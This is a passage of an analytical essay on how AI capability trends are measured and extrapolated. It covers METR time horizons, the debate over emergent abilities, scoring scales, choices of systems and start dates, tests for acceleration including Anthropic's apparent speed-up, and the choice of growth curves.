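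Horizons at low success rates are as hard to measure as those at 99%, because they depend on tasks longer than any in the suite. The formula gives Opus 4.6 a 20% horizon of 123 hours with the model's own slope and 44 hours with the shared slope, but the longest task in METR's suite takes less than 30 hours. To find out whether a system can occasionally complete a dangerous task, evaluators would do better to test it on that task many times, in many variations, than to extend a curve fitted to other tasks.

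## Choosing the scale of measurement

The same progress can look sudden, steady or explosive, depending on what a chart's vertical axis measures. The analyst's first choice is how to score a single task.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Suppose a task has ten equally hard steps, and a mistake on one doesn't affect the others. The table shows four AI systems that differ only in how reliably they complete a step.

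| Success on each step | Average steps right out of ten | Chance of getting all ten right | Steps in a row with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 11% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 | 35% | 7 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% | 14 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% | 69 |

With partial credit, the system improves modestly, from 8 steps to 9.9. If only perfect runs count, it goes from usually failing to usually succeeding. The last column works like a time horizon measured in steps instead of minutes. It roughly doubles each time the error rate halves, so it grows 22-fold.

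All-or-nothing scoring also hides early progress. A system with a 50% chance of getting each step right completes a ten-step task about once in 1,000 attempts. On a test of 100 such tasks, it would score zero about nine times out of ten, the same score as a system that can't do any of the steps.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers call an ability emergent if small language models lack it, larger ones have it, and the small models' results could not have been used to predict it. Three-digit addition is a well-known example. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, GPT-3 could not add reliably until it reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and Google's LaMDA could not do so until it reached 68 billion.

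Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many sudden jumps in measured ability came from the scoring method. If a language model gets each token (a short piece of text) right with probability p, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability of about p^L, and the average number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p). A smooth rise in p therefore produces a sharp rise in the probability of a fully correct answer but a gradual fall in the number of wrong tokens. The p^L formula treats errors as independent, which they acknowledge is untrue, but it reproduced the published curves fairly well.

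Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea in several ways:

- They rescored GPT-3's answers to multiplication and addition problems by counting wrong tokens. The jumps became smooth improvements.
- They kept the all-or-nothing scoring but used more test questions. Even the smallest versions then scored above chance.
- They examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the abilities that a researcher had labelled emergent appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade.
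- They created new jumps in image classifiers by giving credit only when a network classified several images correctly.

Multiple-choice scoring can produce a jump even in a task with one step. If a model's probability for the right option rises from 34% to 36% while the most likely wrong option stays at 35%, the grade goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, would barely change. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score for LaMDA, the jumps disappeared.

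However, one of their screening methods may have missed some jumps. It divides the total improvement by the typical step between one system and the next. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not count as emergent by this test, despite the 70-point jump at the end.

A common reply is that all-or-nothing scoring is right for some tasks. Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* gives the example of 15 + 23, where the user wants 38 and partial credit for 37 is of little use. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares an ability to jumping a one-metre hurdle. The height an athlete can jump rises gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many reasoning tasks are similar, because one wrong step can ruin everything after it. This reply is consistent with the mathematics.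 Partial credit may give earlier warning of an ability, while all-or-nothing scoring may better show when it becomes useful.

Other evidence suggests that some jumps don't come from the metric. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) found three BIG-Bench tasks where performance jumped under every available metric, including those that give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that scores on two sets of exam questions began to improve only once a system's training error fell below a certain threshold. The threshold was the same for accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer.

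In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) later trained small networks to add long numbers, repeating the training hundreds of times from different random starting points. At many network sizes, the runs split into one group that succeeded and another that failed, even under a continuous measure of error. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Researchers usually train only one network of each size, so they would see the jump and miss the gradual change behind it.

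*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a network during such jumps, using ten training runs at each of five network sizes. On simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply when the network learned which earlier tokens to draw on. Copying these attention patterns into a version of the network saved just before the jump recovered most of the ability. The networks were small, with at most 410 million parameters, but the experiment shows that a jump can reflect a real change in how a network works.

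The debate has therefore moved past whether emergence is real or a mirage. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. A more useful question for forecasters is whether a smooth measure can predict an all-or-nothing one, which Wei called open.

A smooth measure of performance can still be hard to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed multiple-choice results from the raw probability of the right answer to the final grade. On one science benchmark, the raw probability correlated closely with computing power for about 90% of questions. When they compared the right answer with the other options, the share fell to 40%. The grade also depends on the probabilities of the wrong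 answers, which are harder to predict. The Brier score is smooth but has the same problem.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, had more success. They gave language models expert-written solutions and measured how well the models predicted each next token. From these measurements, they extrapolated accuracy over an 18-fold increase in computing power, with about half the error of existing methods. Some all-or-nothing results are therefore predictable, at least within a training run.

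### Hours and doublings

METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail but averages over many tasks, so its horizons can rise steadily even if models switch abruptly from failing individual tasks to passing them. How the trend looks then depends mainly on the axis, and on a logarithmic axis it is roughly a straight line.

Growth in AI time horizons looks explosive on a linear axis. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. On a linear axis, this 426-minute increase is a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic axis, it is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

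A linear axis makes exponential growth seem to have taken off recently, no matter when the chart ends. If a model's time horizon goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 hours, the last doubling adds four hours, while the first two together add three. A logarithmic axis avoids that impression but can make large practical changes look small, because an increase from 8 to 16 hours takes up the same space as an increase from 8 to 16 seconds.

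### Is there a right scale?

Lewis argues that METR's horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one ability score, show essentially the same picture with different axes. The horizons, plotted in hours, curve steeply upwards, while the index rises in a nearly straight line. Epoch AI estimated at the index's launch that a rise of about five points corresponds to one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, an index that rises 15 points every year corresponds to horizons that grow eightfold a year.

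An analyst could say which picture is right only with a scale on which equal steps are equal gains in capability. A thermometer has such a scale for temperature, since a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as one from 20 to 30. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has one. A system that scores 60% on a maths test is probably better at maths than one that scores 40%, but it isn't 50% better.

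Epoch AI says its scale is linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear on this scale. Lewis objects that the size of the steps comes from the S-shaped curve Epoch AI chose to relate ability to scores. On that curve, with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark takes one unit of ability, and going from 50% to 88% takes two. A different curve would space the systems differently. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fit the scores about as well as the S-curve, explaining 86.8% of the variation compared with 86.4%.

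Algebra makes Lewis's case stronger. Take Epoch AI's formula for a score, σ(α(C − D)), with capability C and difficulty D. If S = e^C and R = e^D, it becomes

score = 1 ÷ (1 + (R/S)^α)

C and S give identical predicted scores, so no benchmark result could favour one over the other. But if C rises in a straight line, S rises exponentially. The formula using S and R is also METR's success curve, with S in place of the horizon and R in place of task length. Epoch AI plots the equivalent of the logarithm of the horizon, while a chart in hours shows the horizon itself.

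Lewis also suggests why horizons might grow exponentially even if ability doesn't. The time people need may rise exponentially as tasks get harder, and psychologists have found that completion times tend to vary by multiples rather than by fixed amounts. Each equal gain in ability would then multiply the horizon by the same factor. If so, the exponential curve reflects how people's times relate to difficulty as much as it reflects anything about AI. This reinterpretation is plausible, but it doesn't change when AI systems will manage tasks that take people a month.

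Lewis is right that neither scale is the true measure of capability, but one can still be better for a particular purpose. Hours are the natural unit for a question about month-long tasks, and the index is better for comparing systems on benchmarks that have no human completion times.

One scale can also predict better than another. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in February 2019, and GPT-4 had one of about 4 minutes in March 2023. A straight line through those two points would have predicted a horizon of 7 minutes for November 2025 if plotted in hours, and about 90 minutes if plotted in log hours. Opus 4.5, released that month, had a horizon of nearly five hours, so both forecasts were too low, the linear one by a factor of more than 40 and the logarithmic one by a factor of 3. That is a good reason to extrapolate in log hours, though it doesn't prove that equal ratios of time are equal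 gains in ability.

### When task length doesn't match difficulty

METR's success curve assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the logarithm of task length with a flexible curve, f, that the data determine:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − βf(log2 t)

Here p is the chance of success, a is the system's ability, t is the task length and β is a slope that all systems share. The curve f converts task length into difficulty. It can rise at any rate or stay flat, but it can't fall. If f is a straight line, the formula is the shared-slope version of METR's curve.

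They fitted a second version based on item response theory. It gives every task its own difficulty, which equals f plus an adjustment for the task's family and another for the task itself. It also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to have the same result.

The conversion curve was mostly close to a straight line, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where multiplying the horizon by a given factor takes much less improvement than elsewhere. In the second version, a system with a four-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon had similar success rates at every task length from 15 seconds to 16 hours.

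Both versions did better on average than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 held-out measures, which combine four scoring rules with three ways of weighting tasks. Two of the rules score all the predicted probabilities. The other two test the 50% and 80% horizons directly, penalizing failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones.

Much of the improvement came from GPT-4-era systems, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of these systems' new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. For most individual systems, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling them. The curves for the strongest systems hardly changed, and a forecast's starting level would hardly change either.

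The growth rate is affected more, because many estimates start with GPT-4, which is in the flat stretch. With a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, the doubling time is 4.7 months. The doubling time would be 4.1 months if GPT-4's horizon were really 2 minutes, and 5.4 months if it were 8 minutes. An estimate from a line fitted to many systems would change less.

Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores, once rescaled, nearly reproduce METR's horizons, and they do so more closely than the horizons from the same fit. METR's method may therefore measure ability well but convert it into minutes less well. A system's ability score depends on its results across the whole suite, so a flat stretch in the middle doesn't distort the score much.

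This supports Lewis's view that METR's logarithmic plot and an ability index show nearly the same thing. It also suggests that forecasters can trust the overall shape of METR's plot more than a jump within the flat stretch. It doesn't show that the ability scale is the true one, because that scale also depends on an assumed S-curve.

The result may not hold for longer tasks. METR's longest tasks take people up to 30 hours, and nobody knows how difficulty increases beyond that. If difficulty barely increased between one-day and one-month tasks, a small gain in ability would extend the horizon from one day to one month. The horizon would stall in that range, even as ability kept rising, if difficulty increased unusually steeply. Either could change the date of a one-month horizon even if the pace of AI progress stayed the same.

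### What survives a change of scale

Suppose a developer releases four systems six months apart, and their success curves have a slope of 1. The table describes their progress in four ways.

| System | 50% horizon | Doublings since the first | Success on one-hour tasks | Success on 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 hour | 0 | 50% | 6% |
| Second | 2 hours | 1 | 67% | 11% |
| Third | 4 hours | 2 | 80% | 20% |
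| Fourth | 8 hours | 3 | 89% | 33% |

Progress is speeding up when measured in hours but steady when measured in doublings. The gains shrink on one-hour tasks and grow on 16-hour tasks. The systems rank in the same order in all four columns.

Changing the scale of a measure doesn't affect which system leads, or whether and when a system passed a given target, as long as the new scale preserves order. For example, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) used a set of mathematical programming problems to compare METR's success curve with one in which success falls exponentially with human time. The two curves ranked AI systems very similarly.

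The ranking of systems can change if an analyst rescales results before averaging them. Suppose one system has horizons of 1 hour in one domain and 16 hours in another, and a second system has horizons of 5 hours in both. The first has the higher arithmetic mean, 8.5 hours against 5. Averaging the logarithms and converting back to hours gives geometric means of 4 and 5 hours, so the second system ranks higher.

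Changing the scale can change whether one system is twice as capable as another, or whether one advance was bigger than another. It can also change whether AI capability is accelerating, so a claim of acceleration needs to name its scale. "The doubling time of METR's horizon fell from seven months to four" is a definite claim about hours, and it can be right even if progress looks steady on another scale.

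A sharp break in a trend is stronger evidence of a change in pace than a gradual curve is. Rescaling the axis smoothly multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor, so the break remains. Epoch AI found such a break around 2024 in both its capabilities index and METR's time horizons.

Lewis suggests that the break could come from the tests. METR's shortest tasks form a separate set, and success on them may rise more gradually with ability than success on the longer tasks. Steady improvement would then seem to speed up as systems moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. Similarly, benchmarks released since 2024 separate systems of similar ability about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test the kind of reasoning that newer systems are trained for. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since the index may already correct for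 the difference.

Data from developers that lag behind the leaders could help show whether the break comes from the tests or from faster AI progress. If it comes from the tests, these developers' progress should speed up when they reach the score at which the leaders' progress did, even if that happens a year later. If AI progress itself sped up in 2024, theirs could speed up at a lower score.

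## Choosing the AI systems and the start date

Analysts estimate a doubling time by fitting a line to the horizons of a set of AI systems, so the result depends on which systems they include and how far back the set goes. These choices can matter more than anything covered so far. On its original tasks, METR gets a doubling time of 196 days if the line starts in 2019 and 109 days if it starts in 2024. By comparison, changing the human completion times moved the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried.

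### Which systems count

Epoch AI used four selections in its April 2026 study of whether progress has sped up:

- **Record-setters.** A system counts only if it beat every earlier one. METR and Epoch AI have usually done this.
- **Main releases.** All the numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind count, but minor variants don't.
- **Best available each day.** Every day counts once, with the score of the best system released so far.
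- **Interpolated daily best.** This also counts every day once, but the score rises in a straight line from one record to the next.

Record-setting systems suit a forecast of when AI will first be able to do something. Their scores tend to be slightly too high, because a system is more likely to set a record if measurement error raised its score. This bias mostly raises the level of the trend, but it also raises the estimated growth rate if the newest measurements are the noisiest, as they are in METR's data.

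Leaving out a single release can change the doubling time more than choosing between all systems and only those that set a record. On its original task suite, METR has time horizons for ten systems released in 2025, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February to Claude Opus 4.5 in November. A line through all ten gives a doubling time of 150 days, and a line through the seven record-setters gives 147 days. Removing Opus 4.5 from the record-setters raises the doubling time to 179 days.

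Counting days instead of releases can make progress appear to speed up when it hasn't. Suppose capability doubles every four months throughout, and a developer releases a system every eight months for two years, then every two months. The best available system is up to eight months behind the developer's progress in the first period and up to two months behind in the second. Averaged over successive eight-month periods, the daily best rises by 2, 2, 2.75 and then 2 doublings. The third rise implies a doubling time of 2.9 months, although only the release schedule changed. Interpolating between records removes this effect, which is why Epoch AI included that option.

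Some systems are missing from every selection. On its page of Time Horizon 1.1 results, METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent systems without a horizon, and warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable systems. According to *The Customer Is the Builder*, METR also leaves out systems with a 50% horizon above 16 hours when it fits the trend. This rule removes unreliable measurements but biases the growth rate downwards. If three new systems all have true horizons of 16 hours and METR measures them at 8, 16 and 32 hours, the rule drops only the overestimate. The geometric mean of the other two is 11.3 hours, half a doubling too low.

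### Starting before or after a jump

Suppose a developer releases ten systems six months apart. The horizon doubles from each system to the next, except between the seventh and the eighth, when it grows eightfold. The growth rate is the same before and after the jump, but the fitted doubling time depends on which system the trend line starts from.

| First system in the fit | Systems in the fit | Doubling time |
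|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 4.8 months |
| Seventh, just before the jump | 4 | 3.8 months |
| Eighth, just after the jump | 3 | 6 months |

For a target ten doublings away, the second line gives a wait of a little over three years and the third gives five. The full series is the best guide if similar jumps will keep coming every few years, and the third line is the best guide if the jump was a one-off. The second line is wrong in both cases because it spreads one jump over only 18 months. It is also the line an analyst is most likely to draw after noticing that progress seemed to speed up with the eighth system.

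Estimates from very short windows are especially fragile. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. METR later estimated 109 days for 2024 onwards on the same suite, which is shorter than Greenblatt's estimate for either year. Part of the reason is that Opus 4.5 came out after Greenblatt wrote in August. Separate estimates for each year may also miss progress between the last system of one year and the first of the next.

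### How METR's doubling time fell from seven months to under four

METR's estimate of the doubling time has had three main versions. In March 2025 it was about seven months, for systems released since 2019. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged suite of 228 tasks. Most people now quote the doubling time since 2023 on that suite, which is 131 days, or a little over four months. Using the longer tasks of Time Horizon 2, released in November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months.

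The January release makes it possible to separate the causes of the first change, because METR published doubling times for both suites and several start dates:

| Start of the line | Original suite (170 tasks) | Time Horizon 1.1 (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (95% interval 162–223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 2025 paper's estimate was 207 days, so the total fall to 131 days is 76 days. It breaks down like this:

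1. Adding the systems released later in 2025, with the same tasks and start date, took the estimate from 207 to 196 days.
2. Moving the start from 2019 to 2023 took it from 196 to 165.
3. Switching to the new suite took it from 165 to 131.

However, how much of the fall each change explains depends on which is made first. Switching suites first, with the start still in 2019, leaves the doubling time at 196 days, so moving the start to 2023 accounts for the whole fall to 131 days. The new tasks speed up the trend only if the line starts recently. One reason is that METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so the line from 2019 still uses their old horizons. METR notes that this longer trend is now slightly less straight.

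Most of the faster growth since 2023 comes from weaker results for old systems. Between the two suites, the horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while that of Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes. These changes add 0.77 doublings to the gap between the two systems, and GPT-4's fall accounts for four-fifths of that increase. However, GPT-5's horizon rose a lot, from 138 to 214 minutes.

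To check whether its new testing software was responsible, METR ran five systems on the original tasks with both the old software and the new. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software. With the new software, o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. On the new tasks, three systems had almost the same horizons with either version. METR concluded that the change in tasks mattered more than the change in software, and that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty because it had no rigid criteria for choosing them.

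The new estimate of 131 days lies within the old confidence interval, but that interval shows how much the result might change with an entirely new set of tasks. METR kept 155 of the original 170 tasks, some in revised form, so the estimate should have moved much less.

Time Horizon 2 is also weak evidence that progress sped up again during 2026. Its doubling time of 3.6 months is about 16% shorter than the 4.3 months (131 days) in Time Horizon 1.1, but a fall of that size could come from the change of tasks alone. The previous change of suite shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 20%. To find out whether progress sped up, an analyst would need to test the same systems on both suites and fit both lines over the same dates.

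The choice of start date strongly affects forecasts for 2026. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. Extrapolating from there with the three rates for Time Horizon 1.1 gives a horizon at the end of 2026 of 21 hours at the rate since 2019, 42 hours at the rate since 2023, and 116 hours at the rate since 2024. Cotra's median forecast in January 2026 was close to the lowest of these figures, and the revised guess in March was close to the highest.

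Using a recent start date assumes that whatever caused the recent pace will continue. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, accepts the faster pace but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that progress will slow because developers have been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning and can't sustain that rate once it takes up a sizable share of their spending on computing power.

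### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI ran the most systematic test for a speed-up, checking which curve would have made the best predictions. It used four measures of capability: its own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon on Time Horizon 1.1, an index of maths benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. It prepared the data for each measure in the four ways listed above.

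It then fitted eight curves to each dataset. The first was a straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress. The second was a pair of lines, one for reasoning systems (those trained to work through a problem at length before answering) and one for all others. The third was a line whose slope could change at a date estimated from the data. The other five curved upwards continuously, ranging from one that barely accelerates to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

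The test imitates real forecasting:

1. Fit every curve to the early data only. For METR's horizons, this meant data up to January 2024.
2. Predict all the later results and record the errors.
3. Add the next data point, refit, and predict again.
4. Average the errors over all the rounds.

Epoch AI chose in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months, and also calculated errors for the next release and for three, nine and twelve months. A curve with more parameters always fits past data at least as well as a simpler version of itself, but it ranks higher here only if it predicts better. To check whether each winner depended on particular data, Epoch AI repeated the comparison after removing one release, or a tenth of the days, at a time. Any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these repeats counted as one of the best.

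On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up compared with a straight line from 2023 onwards, for all four selections of systems. Fitting separate lines to reasoning systems and the others predicted best overall. Reasoning systems started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several upward curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

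On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. WeirdML gives AI systems only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on these conditions in training. The result is also less certain because only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning systems. The three measures that showed a speed-up are concentrated in programming and maths, where a program can check the answers, so the speed-up may not extend to other work.

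The study is strong evidence that a straight line from 2023 is too slow for these measures, but weaker evidence for dividing the systems by whether they reason. Adding data step by step keeps later results out of each curve, but the analysts already knew in April 2026 that reasoning systems had done well. A forecaster in January 2024 would not have thought to fit a separate line to them. Developers also made other changes in the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. Epoch AI acknowledges that its division isn't clean.

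### METR's before-and-after ratio for Anthropic

A second possible speed-up came later. From August to October 2026, a small METR team worked at Anthropic with access to internal data to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team concluded that Anthropic's AI systems were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, so outsiders can examine only part of it.

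The main public estimate is a ratio of two slopes on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is less certain overall and would not be surprised by a ratio nearer 1.3 or 3. If the later pace held, progress that used to take two years would take about 18 months at a ratio of 1.3, 13 months at 1.9 and eight months at 3.

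A ratio like this is less stable than either slope, because moving the break date changes both slopes. In the series of ten systems above, the true growth rate never changes. If the earlier line covers the first seven systems and the later line starts with the seventh, the ratio is 1.6. If the earlier line still covers the first seven but the later line starts with the eighth, the ratio is 1. If the earlier line covers the first eight and the later line covers only the last two, the ratio is 0.86, and growth seems to have slowed.

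Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public systems in Anthropic's data could, on their own, fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in the rate of progress. In Mowshowitz's view, Anthropic's unreleased systems don't fit that explanation, and including the most recent of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The choice of systems therefore affects the explanation more than the estimate. The explanation matters for forecasts because a steeper line implies that the gains will continue, while a single jump is little evidence of next year's pace.

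The ratio also depends on the period before the break. Epoch AI's results suggest that the industry had already sped up in 2024, so a baseline that starts in March 2024 includes some of the faster period. Starting it in 2023 would probably give a higher ratio. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the baseline differently, as the twelve months before October 2025. Anthropic's safety policy calls acceleration dramatic only if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. This standard is stricter because an average over 19 months can be well below the fastest rate within them.

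The choice of index matters at least as much. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' systems. According to Bot Mutiny, METR has two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent speed-up is only a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its systems to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make 1.9 the better guide to its real progress. The ratio also depends on how much real progress each point on the index represents. If a point represents 20% less after the break than before it, a ratio of 1.9 shrinks to about 1.5.

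The range of 1.1 to 2.9 extends beyond the 95% interval at both ends. The interval covers uncertainty within only one specification, so the range is a better indication of how much is known. Every value in the range is above 1, which supports some acceleration, but the public numbers don't establish a doubling. METR's confidence in a doubling is based partly on the redacted evidence.

### Testing a break chosen after seeing the data

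An analyst who looks at a chart, picks the date where the line seems to bend and then tests for a change at that date will too often find a break where there is none. A standard test gives a false alarm 5% of the time for a date fixed in advance. If the analyst tried ten dates and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

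The remedy is to include the search in the test:

1. Fit one straight line to the real data, and measure how far the points scatter around it.
2. Try every permissible break date, with at least three or four systems on each side, and note the biggest improvement over the single line.
3. Simulate thousands of series with steady growth, the same release dates and the same scatter. Search each one for its best break in the same way.
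4. Compare the improvements. If fewer than 5% of the simulated series improve as much as the real one, the search alone is an unlikely explanation.

Economists use a version of this called the sup-F test. If the analysis includes only record-setting systems, the simulation should generate all the systems and then select the records, because selecting records can itself bend a trend. The analyst should also report every break date that fits almost as well as the best one, and the slope ratio at each.

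Epoch AI checks its bending line with a simpler safeguard, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each extra parameter. With 11 systems, a break that adds two parameters has to reduce the squared error by about 35% to outweigh the penalty. A search over many dates can sometimes find a reduction that large by chance, so Epoch AI's prediction test is stronger evidence than the BIC.

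New data provide the best test if the analyst fixes both trend lines before the data arrive. *The Customer Is the Builder* does something similar in retrospect, fitting a trend only to systems released before coding agents took off and comparing that trend with later systems. The same test can be applied to METR's early hint of a speed-up. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues noted that the trend might have accelerated since 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but *METR Time Horizons* reports that this estimate rested on only six data points.

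The best system measured at the time was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour. For Opus 4.5, nine months later, a seven-month doubling time predicts about 2 hours 20 minutes, and a four-month doubling time predicts about 4 hours 25 minutes. METR measured 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite. That is much closer to the four-month prediction, but the confidence interval ran from under two hours to 21 hours and so included both. For Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the seven-month doubling time predicts 3.2 hours and the four-month one predicts 7.1 hours. METR measured 12 hours. The low end of the confidence interval was 5.3 hours, which rules out the seven-month prediction unless Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own horizon was near the top of its range. The faster growth suggested by six data points turned out to be real and, if anything, underestimated.

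Anthropic's apparent speed-up has not yet been tested this way. Testing it would require fixing the October 2025 break and both slopes now, then comparing the two lines with the scores of systems that Anthropic finishes in 2027. If the later slope is 1.9 times the earlier one, the gap between the lines grows each year by almost a year of progress at the earlier rate, so a few new systems should be enough to tell them apart.

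## Choosing the curve to extrapolate

The formula that converts a current horizon into a date assumes that every doubling takes the same time. Doubling times could instead get shorter or longer, or horizons could level off. All four curves give similar dates for the next few doublings, but their dates for a horizon of many years can differ by seven years or more.

### Four kinds of growth

In these formulas, H is the horizon after t months and H0 is the horizon at the start.

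- Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, T: H = H0 × 2^(t/T). On a logarithmic axis it is a straight line.
- In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so the line bends upwards. Many formulas do this. A quadratic curve, for example, adds a term in t² to the number of doublings.
- Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth that reaches infinity on a definite date, t*. In the simplest version, H = H0 ÷ (1 − t/t*), each doubling takes half as long as the last.
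- S-shaped growth levels off at a ceiling, L. The usual formula is the logistic, H = L × σ(k(t − m)), where k sets the steepness and m is the turning point. At the turning point the horizon is half of L and is gaining hours at its fastest rate. Well below the ceiling, the curve is almost exactly exponential.

Suppose a horizon is one hour today and will double in roughly four months. The table continues it in four ways.

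| Months from now | S-curve with a 100-hour ceiling | Exponential | Quadratic | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.9 hours | 4 hours | 4.5 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 16 | 14 hours | 16 hours | 25 hours | 29 hours |
| 24 | 39 hours | 64 hours | 174 hours | 415 hours |
| 32 | 72 hours | 256 hours | 1,510 hours | 40,000 hours |
| 40 | 91 hours | 1,024 hours | 16,384 hours | infinite |

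After eight months the curves are within about 15% of each other, while METR's error margins have typically been a factor of two in each direction. Even after 16 months the highest curve is only twice the lowest, but after 24 months it is more than ten times the lowest.

The ceiling of an S-curve is especially hard to estimate early on. Raising it from 100 hours to 1,000 changes the 16-month figure only from 14 hours to 16. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting an S-curve, since small differences in the early data can produce very different ceilings. It also calls the logistic a poor fit because growth has not slowed, but a logistic with a high enough ceiling fits steady exponential growth as well as an exponential does.

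Analysts who need an S-curve often choose its ceiling themselves. *AI 2027* fitted one to AI systems' scores on METR's RE-Bench to forecast when they would reach 1.5, its estimate of the best human's score. It set the ceiling at 2.0 and reported that any value from 1.75 to 2.25 gave similar dates. All of those ceilings are above 1.5, and a curve with a ceiling of 1.4 would never have reached that score. When a critic used a computer to fit the ceiling, it came out barely above the scores AI systems already had.

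### An S-curve that had already turned

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They used the horizons of 15 record-setting systems, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and proceeded as follows:

1. They took METR's 50% horizons as exact and plotted them against release dates.
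2. They fitted a logistic curve, choosing the ceiling, steepness and turning point that gave the smallest average squared error in the horizons themselves, not in their logarithms.
3. They read off the turning point, which was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.
4. They compared the average squared error with that of METR's exponential curve. It was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for the exponential.

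The errors must be in squared minutes, although Ge and colleagues don't state the unit. The square roots of the errors are 5 and 18, and an error of 18 hours would be far larger than any horizon in the data. So the S-curve typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

That comparison measures errors in minutes, which favours the S-curve. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, which minimises errors in doublings, so the line will usually have larger errors in minutes than a curve fitted to minimise them.

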